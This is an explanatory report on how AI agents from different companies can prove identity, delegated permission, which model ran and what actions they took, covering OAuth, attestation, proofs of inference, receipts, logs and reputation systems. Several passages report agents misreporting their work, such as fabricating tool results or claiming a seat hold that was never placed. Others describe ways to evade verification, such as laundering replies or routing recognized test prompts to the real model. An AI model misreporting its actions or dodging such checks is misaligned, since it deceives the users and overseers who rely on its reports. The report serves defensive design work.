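In OAuth token exchange, the travel agent presents its token to a central authorization server and requests another for the booking agent. The server decides what the new token allows. If the traveler withdraws her permission, the server can refuse to issue more tokens. But each handoff needs a call to the server, and a company that receives the token must already recognize the server that issued it.

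The token exchange standard, RFC 8693, defines an optional field that records which agent acts for whom, so Prakash's claim that token exchange leaves no record of the earlier chain is too strong. However, under the standard, services should base access decisions on the current agent and treat earlier agents in the chain as background information. NIST points to two OAuth extensions that fill some other gaps. Rich Authorization Requests let an agent request a specific action instead of broad access, and Transaction Tokens carry a user's context from one service to the next. According to Prakash, Transaction Tokens work only inside a single trust domain, so they wouldn't reach from the travel company to the booking company.

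Workload identity systems identify the running program. SPIFFE, the most established, issues the short-lived certificates used in the authentication steps above, and companies such as Uber, Stripe and Netflix run it in production. The IETF's WIMSE group is extending the approach to programs that work across several systems. Neither SPIFFE nor WIMSE conveys the traveler's permission. Prakash considers SPIFFE too slow and too heavy for agents that exist for a few minutes, but gives no measurements. Kasselman and colleagues recommend it for such short-lived programs because it issues and renews credentials automatically.

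A verifiable credential is a signed statement about an agent that the agent can show to anyone. For example, an airline association might certify that the booking agent may sell its members' tickets. The travel agent can verify the signature without contacting the association. Zou and colleagues would require such a credential for every skill and tool an agent advertises, bound to that agent's key so that no other agent can use it. This would be a clear improvement on A2A cards, where publishers write their own descriptions. The travel agent still needs a reason to trust the association, which could certify a bad seller.

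Any holder of a narrowing token such as AIP's can restrict the permission and pass it on without contacting a server. The idea goes back to macaroons, a token format from 2014. Whoever checks a macaroon needs the secret that created it and could use that secret to forge new ones, so the format doesn't suit companies that don't trust each other. AIP uses Biscuit, a newer format in which the checker needs only a public key.

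| Design | What it proves best | Who can narrow a permission | Main weakness between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | That a user allowed access | The authorization server | The receiver must already recognize the server |
| SPIFFE and WIMSE | Which program is making the request | Nobody, since they identify programs only | No user permission |
| Verifiable credentials | What an outside body has certified | Depends on the scheme | The receiver must trust the issuer |
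| AIP | How a permission passed from user to agent | Every holder | Hard to revoke before expiry |

The designs can be combined. Kasselman and colleagues use workload identity to establish which agent is calling and OAuth to establish what it may do. In the travel case, workload certificates could identify the three agents. A narrowing token could carry the permission, since the companies share no authorization server.

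AIP has two weaknesses that matter for this use. First, neither of Prakash's implementations checks for revoked keys; he relies on tokens that last less than an hour. Second, each company publishes its agents' public keys on its own domain, in a file signed with one of those keys. An attacker who hijacked the domain could fool a new client by putting a different key in the file and signing with that. Prakash expects the signature to expose a forged file, but it would do so only for a client that already has the real key.

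### What the checks cost

The cryptography is fast. Prakash measured 0.05 milliseconds to verify a simple AIP token in Rust and 0.19 milliseconds in Python. Each handoff adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and a token with five handoffs takes less than a millisecond to verify. AIP added about 0.2 milliseconds to calls to an MCP server. When one agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated a task to another, creating, extending and verifying the token took 2.35 milliseconds out of 2.75 seconds, or 0.086% of the total. The models' replies took almost all the rest.

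Prakash ran these tests on a single computer. In practice, a payment agent has to fetch a booking company's public key over the internet the first time they deal with each other, though it can store the key for later requests. Fetching the key would probably take longer than all the cryptography, but this delay is still no reason to leave agents unauthenticated. The greater burden is likely to be issuing keys, replacing them and agreeing on which issuers to accept.

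The evidence on security is thinner. AIP rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's test, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each, such as altering a token or presenting an expired one. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six. The other two broke rules that AIP itself introduces, which limit the number of handoffs and require a stated purpose for each. A malicious agent could satisfy the purpose requirement by writing "flight booking". The test did not include a hijacked agent or the replay of a still-valid token, and Prakash expects the token to give little or no protection in those two cases.

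### What identification reveals about the user

A chain of permissions can reveal private information about the person who started it. Flanagan imagines a traveler who tells her agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. None of the companies involved needs all of this information, but someone could piece it together from a detailed record of her instructions. A list of the airline websites she visited would reveal much less.

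AIP makes this problem worse because every handoff must state a purpose that every later holder of the token can read. The booking agent could also read the €300 limit in the traveler's block. If the travel agent attached the chain to its first request, the booking company would know, before quoting a price, that she might pay €60 more than its usual fare. An OAuth server could protect the traveler by issuing a token that mentions only the €240 and leaves out the history, an omission that Prakash counts against OAuth.

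An agent's identifier can also threaten its user's privacy, even if it contains no name. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes giving each agent an opaque identifier that the platform never reassigns. If the traveler always used the same agent, then an airline, a clinic and an employer could compare their logs and see that they were dealing with the same person. Using a different identifier for each service would prevent this, but it would also make it harder for services to share warnings about a bad agent or build up a shared track record.

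Flanagan points out that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. The payment agent has to connect the charge with a card, but the booking agent may only need to know that someone has authorized €240. Airlines need a passenger's name to issue a ticket, so the traveler can't be fully anonymous, but her own agent can keep her budget and her reasons for the trip private.

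### Where the standards stand in late 2026

Companies can already use established standards such as OAuth, SPIFFE and mutual TLS for agents, and NIST recommends that they start with these. Most specifications written specifically for agents are still proposals.

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, but it gains standing only when a working group adopts it. The WIMSE group has adopted the text by Kasselman and colleagues and in September replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which is still far from a finished standard. The August proposals on delegation between organizations and on Carleton's opaque identifiers are individual drafts. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), which two Huawei engineers wrote in February, is also an individual draft.

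Work on tracing delegation is at an even earlier stage. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an exploratory session on how to hold agents accountable when they act across several services. The IETF declined in July, but a session on the subject took place at the November meeting. Minutes from the July meeting also record a session on forming a working group for protocols between agents (IETF, 2026).

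In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can work for agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which in November still described the project as planned. In September, NIST (2026) finalized general guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, and in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for identifying agents. The planned project won't cover external agents from untrusted sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. It may therefore help a company manage its own agents without settling how the payment agent should treat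 an unknown booking company.

The US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

The OpenID Foundation maintains widely used login standards. In March, its community group on identity for AI sent NIST advice on agent security, OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), which is not a specification. The Foundation's AuthZEN specification is more directly usable, since it gives services a common way to check with a separate policy system whether to allow an action. On verifiable credentials, W3C's *CCG Atlantic* minutes (2026) describe an April demonstration of MCP-I, which adds agent identity and delegation credentials to MCP. Its developer, Vouched, has donated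 the specification to bodies including the Agentic AI Foundation.

Consumer payments need the most new work, because the chain has to begin with a key that the payment agent can link to the cardholder. The FIDO Alliance, known for login methods that replace passwords, is studying how to bind an agent's credentials to a user's identity, but NIST said in August that this work was still in its early phases. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) also lists FIDO among the organizations building ways to verify agents and obtain human approval. Mastercard has proposed Verifiable Intent, which would create a cryptographic record of agents' purchases. Until banks and card networks accept such records, many travelers will probably keep giving their agents a card number or a password, and the payment agent will have no reliable way to tell what the travelers agreed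 to.

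## How can an agent prove what it ran and what it did?

The booking agent can present a valid certificate and the traveler's permission even if it isn't running what its owner advertises. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent with correctly issued credentials may be running a compromised model on a tampered-with machine. The booking agent's owner may have switched to a cheaper model, or the agent may report that it placed a hold on a seat when it didn't.

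Large models are expensive to run, so providers have a motive to cut costs in ways that customers can't see in the text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to do this, such as sending requests to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights (the model's learned numbers) less precisely, skipping layers, dropping earlier parts of a conversation, or reusing the answer to a similar question. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls the covert use of a different model "model substitution".

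Some API providers probably do substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to give access to official models without regional limits. They often behaved differently from the official services, and some endpoints showed signs of running a different model from the one advertised. But an audit of three resellers can't show how common substitution is among established companies.

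Agents also report work they haven't done. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes one form of this, tool bypass, in which a model makes up a tool's result instead of calling the tool.

### Remote attestation

Attestation is signed evidence of which software ran, and in what environment. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a region of memory that the processor isolates even from the machine's operating system. Intel, AMD and Arm offer versions. In the travel case, attestation could work like this.

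1. Expected value: The travel agent gets the hash of an approved version of the booking agent's software, perhaps from an auditor who has inspected it.
2. Measurement: When the booking agent starts, the processor hashes the software that it loads into the protected region.
3. Challenge: The travel agent sends a new random number, as in mutual TLS.
4. Report: The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and a public key that the booking agent's software generated inside the region. The manufacturer vouches for the processor's signing key with a certificate.
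5. Check: The travel agent verifies the certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with the expected value.
6. Use: The booking agent signs its quote with the private key that matches the public key in the report. If that key never leaves the region, the quote must come from the measured software.

The measurement is typically a chain of hashes, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. For example, a system might compute m₁ = H(code), then m₂ = H(m₁, weights), then m₃ = H(m₂, system prompt). If someone replaces the model or edits the prompt, m₃ no longer matches the expected value. The processor usually measures only the first software it loads, so that software has to hash the weights and the prompt and add them to the chain. Without this step, the measurement covers the program but not the model.

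A hash identifies software without describing it. If the booking company keeps its code secret, the travel agent needs someone it trusts to describe the software the hash identifies. The company also has to get a new hash approved every time it changes the prompt.

A measurement doesn't cover what the agent reads after it starts. If the booking agent opens a malicious web page at 14:03, its measurement stays the same. A measurement also doesn't cover other agents. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that checks an agent's model, tools and system prompt just before each run, and blocks the run if any of them has changed. The system doesn't repeat the check for agents that the request reaches later, so in the travel case, a good report from the booking agent wouldn't verify the payment agent.

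The travel agent also has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected hardware or tamper with it. Song objects that attestation ties a service to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Mixing Intel and AMD chips is less of a problem, since *AI Identity* (2026) describes a system, CrossGuard, that lets protected environments on the two verify each other.

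Protected hardware can also keep a user's data private. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes encrypting data so that only servers verified as trustworthy can read it.

### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof of inference removes the need to trust a chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which works like a hash, and sends its answer with a proof that a model with those weights produced it. The receiver can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

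Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose a provider multiplies A by B and reports the result C. The receiver picks a random vector r and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. For example, let

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51],

with semicolons between rows. The last number in C should be 50. With r = (1, 2), Br is (17, 23) and A(Br) is (63, 143), but Cr is (63, 145), so the receiver knows that C is wrong. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this test takes over a thousand times fewer multiplications than the usual way of computing C.

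A provider that knew r in advance could choose an error that the test would miss. Proof systems therefore derive their random numbers from a hash of values the provider has already committed to. They also use more elaborate tests, which cover the model's other operations and don't require the receiver to have A and B.

Proofs became much faster in 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that hides the weights. The researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. A single Nvidia H100 chip produced proofs at about 110 tokens per second (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s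 FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). FlashProve is over 5,000 times faster, though the two tests may have used different hardware.

Proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. A request of 1,024 tokens needs a 19 MB proof, which takes about 17 seconds to check. FlashProve reaches its top speed by handling 24 requests at once, and each batch takes nearly four minutes.

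A FlashProve proof doesn't fully establish that a particular model wrote a particular reply. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, the proof by default checks only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it can't detect that a provider cut a reply short. Anthropic's team has machine-checked proofs that the protocol is secure, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise the running code matches the protocol.

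Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including random sampling and where the model stops. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same tokens. The proof is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check. Sable doesn't hide the weights, and someone could reconstruct them from about 20,000 proofs, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

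Both systems prove calculations with whole numbers, but providers normally use floating-point numbers, which computers round at every step. A provider that wants to prove its replies with Sable must therefore serve a slightly different model. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B assigned the highest probability to a different next token than the original did at 13.7% of positions, and it scored 81.8% on MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original.

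Song's FlashProve-Next checks random samples of the ordinary floating-point calculation. If at least half of the work is wrong, each sample has at least an even chance of hitting a faulty part, so the chance that 105 samples all miss is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. But at the default settings, a provider that cheats on just under half of the work can pass every time. Lowering that threshold to 10% requires more samples and makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The prototype is also slow, taking 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

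Faster schemes provide less certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12, whereas zkLLM, an older system for full proofs, took 388 seconds to prove an answer from Llama-2-7B. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adds a check to cryptography that already hides the user's data. This method was about 15 times faster than a full proof on the same model, but its guarantees are weaker.

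### Running the model again

Someone else who has the model can also run it again and compare the results. These won't match exactly, because computers round intermediate sums, and the order of additions depends on the chip and how many requests it is handling. For instance, if a computer keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because it rounds 1004 down both times, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ even though both parties were honest.

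The checker therefore feeds the provider's finished text into its own copy of the model instead of writing a new reply. It then compares the internal values with the provider's, allowing for small differences. Checking a finished text is faster than writing one because the model can process all the words at once.

To make the comparison, the checker needs a record of the provider's internal values, but storing them all takes a lot of space. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider keeps only the largest values from the model's last layer, with their positions, and encodes them as a polynomial. This fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kB for a reply of 1,024 tokens. The checker accepts the reply if enough positions match and the values are close. In tests on three small open models, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical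 precision and raised no false alarms.

This kind of fingerprint shows that the promised model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a cheap model write the reply and the promised model read it once, a trick that Song calls laundering. Any tolerance for rounding also lets a provider skip some of the work. On Qwen3-4B, Song found that a provider that ignored the least relevant earlier words could save up to 15% of the computation at a length of 4,000 tokens, and up to 55% at 16,000 to 32,000, without changing the outputs by more than normal rounding does.

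The checker also needs the weights and the full prompt, which customers of closed models don't have. Customers could instead ask two providers to run the same model. If the providers disagree, a referee finds the first step where their records differ and recomputes only that step. This works only if at least one provider is honest and the calculation can be repeated exactly.

### Testing a service from outside

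A customer who sees only text can still test statistically whether a service runs the promised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the service with a trusted copy of that model. In a simplified version, the customer generates 99 replies to a prompt with the trusted copy and requests one from the service. The customer then scores all 100, for instance by how likely the trusted copy is to write each one, and notes the rank of the service's reply. If the service runs the promised model, every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely. Replies from another model tend to get some ranks more often than others, and the customer can detect this over many prompts.

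A dishonest provider can make substitution harder to detect by substituting the model only some of the time, or by recognizing test prompts and sending those to the real model. Test prompts should therefore look like ordinary requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for the unusual replies that even occasional substitution produces. It needed a few hundred requests, costing cents, to detect services that substituted 10% of their replies, and it kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest services tested.

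Such a test shows how a service behaves over many replies, but not which model produced a particular quote. It is also more useful to the booking company, which buys access to a model, than to the travel agent, which interacts with that model only through the booking agent's prompt and tools.

| Method | Cost and delay | Model size reached | What the receiver relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | One signed report, far cheaper than a proof | Any model that fits on the protected hardware | The chip maker and whoever approved the hash |
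| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times the GPU time, minutes per batch | 400 billion parameters | The cryptography and correct software |
| Sable | 41 to 50 times the running time, 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 32 billion parameters | The cryptography, correct software and public weights |
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, one pass over the finished text | Small open models | A checker with the weights and the prompt |
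| API-TAIL | A few hundred requests, cents | Any model the tester can run | A trusted copy, and a provider that doesn't recognize the test |

(The multiples for FlashProve and Sable use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient.)

A proof that costs 6 cents and takes 90 seconds may be acceptable when a traveler is about to pay €240, but hardly for each of the hundreds of quotes that don't lead to a sale. Attestation is the most practical of these methods for providing evidence with every message.

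None of these methods shows that an answer is right. The promised model can still misread the fare rules or repeat false refund terms from a web page, and a flawless proof will confirm only that this model produced the mistake. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from the guarantee.

### Receipts for actions

The booking agent can show that it placed a hold only with evidence it couldn't have written itself. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the model can only request a tool call, and the surrounding software, the runtime, makes it. The runtime then creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and hashes of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a key that the model never sees, and gives the model the output and the receipt's number. If the model describes a call that has no receipt, or claims five results when the receipt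 records three, the runtime can catch the false claim.

*Epistemic Guard* (2026) moves the signing to a separate program, so the agent's own process can't access the key. Its receipts also distinguish a call that the system rejected before it ran from one that ran and failed. This would expose a booking agent that reports holding a seat after the airline's system returned an error.

Both designs protect a company from its own agent's mistakes. They do less for the travel agent, because the booking company controls the runtime and could sign a receipt for a search that never happened. In *Tool Receipts*, as with macaroons, anyone who can check a receipt could also forge one. *Epistemic Guard* avoids this by using public keys, but the booking company still signs the receipts.

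Signatures from model providers have a similar limit. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and Google sign their models' reasoning, and Google also signs tool calls. The provider can recognize this material when a customer sends it back, but a third party can't use the signatures to verify its origin.

The travel agent gets better evidence if the airline signs the receipt.

| Booking agent's claim | Useful evidence | What could still be wrong |
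|---|---|---|
| It searched for fares today | A dated reply signed by each airline | It may have searched for the wrong day |
| The best fare is €240 | All the fares in those replies | It may have left out a cheaper airline |
| The ticket is refundable | Fare rules signed by the airline | It may have misread the rules |
| It has put a hold on a seat | A hold number and expiry time signed by the airline | The airline may cancel the hold |
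| It runs the advertised model | An attestation report or a proof of inference | The model may make a mistake |

Each receipt should contain the time and a hash of the request. Otherwise, the booking agent could reuse last week's receipt or one from another customer. The main obstacle is that airlines would have to change their systems.

If they won't, the booking company could run its receipt-signing software on protected hardware. The travel agent could then use attestation to check that the approved software made the calls and signed the receipts. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes this kind of combination, based on the IETF's standard architecture for attestation. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) goes further for agents on shared supercomputers. Its system, AEGIS, attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from the job it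 is allowed to do.

### Logs that reveal changes

A collection of receipts doesn't show whether someone has removed or reordered any of them. A hash-chained log makes these changes detectable because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it.

A toy hash shows how this works. It multiplies the previous entry's hash by 3, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The booking agent's log might then look like this.

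| Entry | Recorded action | Previous hash | Calculation | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found 12 fares | 00 | 3 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Quoted €240 | 12 | 3 × 12 + 240 = 276 | 76 |
| 3 | Placed hold number 518 | 76 | 3 × 76 + 518 = 746 | 46 |

The booking agent sends the final hash, 46, to the travel agent, which keeps it. Later, during a dispute about the price, the booking company changes €240 to €260 in entry 2. That entry's hash is now 96, because 3 × 12 + 260 = 296, but entry 3 still contains 76. If the company changes entry 3 to match, the final hash becomes 06, because 3 × 96 + 518 = 806. This doesn't match the 46 that the travel agent kept.

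Without that outside copy, the company could rewrite the whole log and nobody would notice. It could also show different customers different logs, unless they compare their final hashes. The toy hash is easy to defeat, because changing €240 to €340 would leave the hash of entry 2 at 76. Real logs use SHA-256 or a similar function, which prevents this in practice.

*Epistemic Guard* keeps its receipts in a Merkle log, which combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. A company can then prove that the log contains a particular entry without revealing the others. For a log of a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes.

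Now suppose that, between entries 2 and 3, the booking agent also sold the traveler's email address to an advertiser without logging the sale. The log contains the same three entries, the hashes are still 12, 76 and 46, and every check succeeds. If the company had logged the sale and deleted the entry after sending the final hash, the travel agent could have detected the deletion, but an action that was never logged doesn't affect any hash.

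A company can reduce such gaps by sending every tool call through a program that records it, as *Epistemic Guard* does, though the program misses any action that doesn't go through it. Comparing an agent's log with other parties' records can also reveal omissions, such as a hold that appears in the airline's log but not in the booking agent's. But the sale of the email address would appear only in the advertiser's records, which the travel agent is unlikely to see.

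## How can an agent judge a stranger's reliability?

A booking agent can prove its name, its permission and the program it runs, and still be bad at reading fare rules. If the travel agent has never dealt with it, it has to judge the quality of the booking agent's work mainly from the booking company's own Agent Card, which nobody has to check. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that A2A cards and MCP tool listings tell a caller how to make a request, but have no field for how often the result is right, what evidence supports the claim, or when that evidence expires. As a result, a careful agent and a careless one can publish identical cards.

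The publisher of a false card may believe it. In Mittal's example, a planning agent hires another agent to summarize the contract clauses that say which party covers the other's losses. The hired agent runs on a small, cheap model and returns a fluent summary that mixes up the two parties. Nothing in the exchange signals a problem, so the planner copies the summary into its final document.

### The market for lemons

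Mittal's argument comes from the economist George Akerlof, who showed in 1970 how a market can fail when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones ("lemons"). In Mittal's version, a share λ of providers are reliable and give right results with probability r_H. The rest do so with the lower probability r_L. Callers pay more for providers they believe to be more reliable, but if all cards look alike, they can only expect the average,

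λr_H + (1 − λ)r_L.

Suppose half the agents are right 92% of the time and the other half 55%, and callers can't tell them apart. If callers pay one cent per job for each percentage point of accuracy they expect, they expect 73.5% and pay every agent 73.5 cents. A reliable agent that costs 80 cents per job to run loses money and leaves. Once only unreliable agents remain, the price falls to 55 cents. A reliable agent with lower costs might stay, but its owner could switch to a cheaper model without losing any income. Better wording on the card can't prevent this, because unreliable agents would copy any wording that earned a higher price.

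A test can keep unreliable providers from posing as reliable ones if it is expensive for them to pass. In the example, an unreliable provider gains 37 cents per job by posing as a reliable one. Mittal proves that a test separates the two types when passing it costs reliable providers at most this gain and costs unreliable ones more. A test that costs reliable providers 5 cents per job and unreliable ones 40 cents would work.

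The proposed remedy, a "Trust Layer" above MCP and A2A, has three parts. Providers publish claims with evidence, such as that an agent is right 91% of the time on a named test, does worse on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens, and runs version 3.2. Callers send trial tasks whose answers they already know, or rely on an outside examiner who publishes a test record that others can reproduce. Each agent also has a shared history of results, and old evidence no longer counts once the agent's model changes.

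Mittal does not measure a live system. The paper's simulation contains no language models and follows the same assumptions as the proofs. One of its comparisons is also skewed in favor of the Trust Layer. A chain of five agents succeeds 5% of the time in the unchecked market and more than 80% of the time with the Trust Layer, but only the second figure includes a check that catches half the errors at each step. With the same checks, the unreliable agents in the unchecked market would succeed 28% of the time.

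The collapse is a worst case because callers in the unchecked market learn nothing from experience, whereas a real travel agent eventually finds out whether refunds arrive. The model also assumes that providers know how reliable they are, but the agent in the contract example doesn't know this about itself. A penalty can't deter a provider from overclaiming if it sincerely believes the claim, though a test can still expose the error. The remedy also works only if tasks have checkable answers and agents keep the same names.

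### What the travel agent could rely on instead

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six bases for trust between agents.

| Basis | What the travel agent relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The booking agent's own card | Anyone can write one |
| Brief | A credential signed by an outside body | The issuer may be careless or the credential out of date |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what ran | The program may be bad at the job |
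| Reputation | Ratings from earlier customers | The customers may be fake |
| Stake | A deposit that the booking agent loses if it cheats | Someone has to detect and judge the cheating |
| Constraint | Limits on what the booking agent can do | The limits also block some useful work |

They conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. They would require proofs and stakes for actions that can do serious harm, and use reputation only to rank candidates or decide whom to check more often. They base this judgment on a comparison of designs, not on experiments. By their account, A2A relies mainly on claims and constraints, and the payment protocol AP2 on signed mandates from the user.

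A credential is evidence only of what its issuer examined. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes OpenAgenet, a pilot network in which registrars check the evidence behind an agent's identity and a central service signs the versions it accepts. The travel agent could learn from this that a booking agent is a current, accepted member, but not how often its quotes are right. An examiner who tests quality would provide that information. Mittal concedes that such an examiner could collude with a provider, and that repeating a test exposes invented results but not a biased choice of questions.

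### What a clean record shows

Suppose the examiner gives the booking agent 300 tasks and finds no failures. If the tasks are independent, an agent with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^300 chance of such a record, which drops to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300),

or just under 1%. The examiner can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n tasks, a good approximation for this limit is 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tasks. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

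The limit holds only if the next task resembles the tested ones. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of direct flights but 10% of trips with a connection. It has a 74% chance of a clean record on 300 direct flights, but that record is almost no evidence of how well it handles connections. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that agents can inflate their reputations by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

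The limit is also misleading when an agent is chosen because it has the best record in a large group. If 1,000 agents each fail 2% of the time, about two of them will by luck complete 300 tasks without a failure. A travel agent that searches a large registry for perfect records may find those two.

An agent's record becomes outdated when its model is updated. A booking agent that handles five quotes a day and changes its base model every two months completes only about 300 quotes with each model. Even if all 300 are correct, that is too few to establish a failure rate much below 1%. Hu and Rong suggest treating a major update as a new probation. Discarding the whole record seems too strict, since the same company still decides whether to pay refunds. But the old record is weak evidence of how well the new model reads fare rules.

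### The price of cheap names

An agent with a bad record can start again under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) used a model to calculate how much this harms a community. Players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 point each, two defectors get nothing, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. In each round, newcomers permanently replace a share α of the players. Everyone can see the history attached to a name.

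When names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. A cheat can escape this punishment by posing as a newcomer if new names are free. The community can still discourage cheating if newcomers "pay their dues", which means they cooperate even though established players sometimes defect against them. For this to work, a cheat who returns under a new name must lose as much from these defections as it gained by cheating.

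If 10% of players leave each round, established players must defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. In a large population with few mistakes, the average payoff per round is then

1 − α/(2 − α),

or 0.947 points instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does substantially better when players occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers therefore pay for the dishonest players they might be. For a new booking company, the dues might be lower prices, smaller jobs or later payment. The cost also grows with turnover. If 25% of players leave each round, the average falls to 0.857, which is a bad sign for agents that exist only for minutes and build a record under their own names.

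An entry fee for each new name would avoid the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may shut out poor honest players. Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary signs one name per person for each community without seeing the name, so even the intermediary can't connect it with the person. Having separate names would reduce the loss of privacy from a lasting record. With agents, the limit of one name would have to apply to operators, because one operator can start a thousand copies.

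A later study reached a similar result by letting successful strategies spread through a population. In 2005, Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, tested tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It loses to players who cheat and change names every round, unless a new name costs more than

(T − R)/w,

where T is the payoff for cheating a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and w the chance of another round. With their payoffs of 5 and 3 and a 90% chance of another round, a name must cost more than 2.2 points. Players who also consider how others treated third parties can defeat the name-changers even when names are free, but only if they cooperate with strangers less than half the time.

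### ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is the largest public attempt to give agents a shared reputation. It is a standard for registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. It defines separate registries for identities, ratings and independent checks of an agent's work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all identity and rating records on three blockchains from the launch in late January to 13 May 2026.

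| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

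Most registrations were placeholders. The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first money from the same source, directly or through other accounts. Some of them may be independent people, for example if a platform funded its customers' accounts. But many groups of these reviewers also gave the same scores and labels to long series of agents, which looks more like automation than separate customers.

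The rules of *ERC-8004* make false ratings easy. They bar owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using a new account. The first draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorize a customer's feedback when it accepted the task. The deployed version dropped this requirement and demands no proof of a transaction. On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or task. The old rule would have kept out strangers with a grudge, but owners could still have authorized feedback from their own accounts.

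The registry also accepts almost any number as a rating, and its built-in summary is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack but not slower ones. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker needs about

n(t − m)/(100 − t)

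perfect ratings to raise the average to t. Lifting ten ratings from an average of 80 to 90 takes ten more. Most agents have so few ratings that, at the median, one was enough to reach 90.

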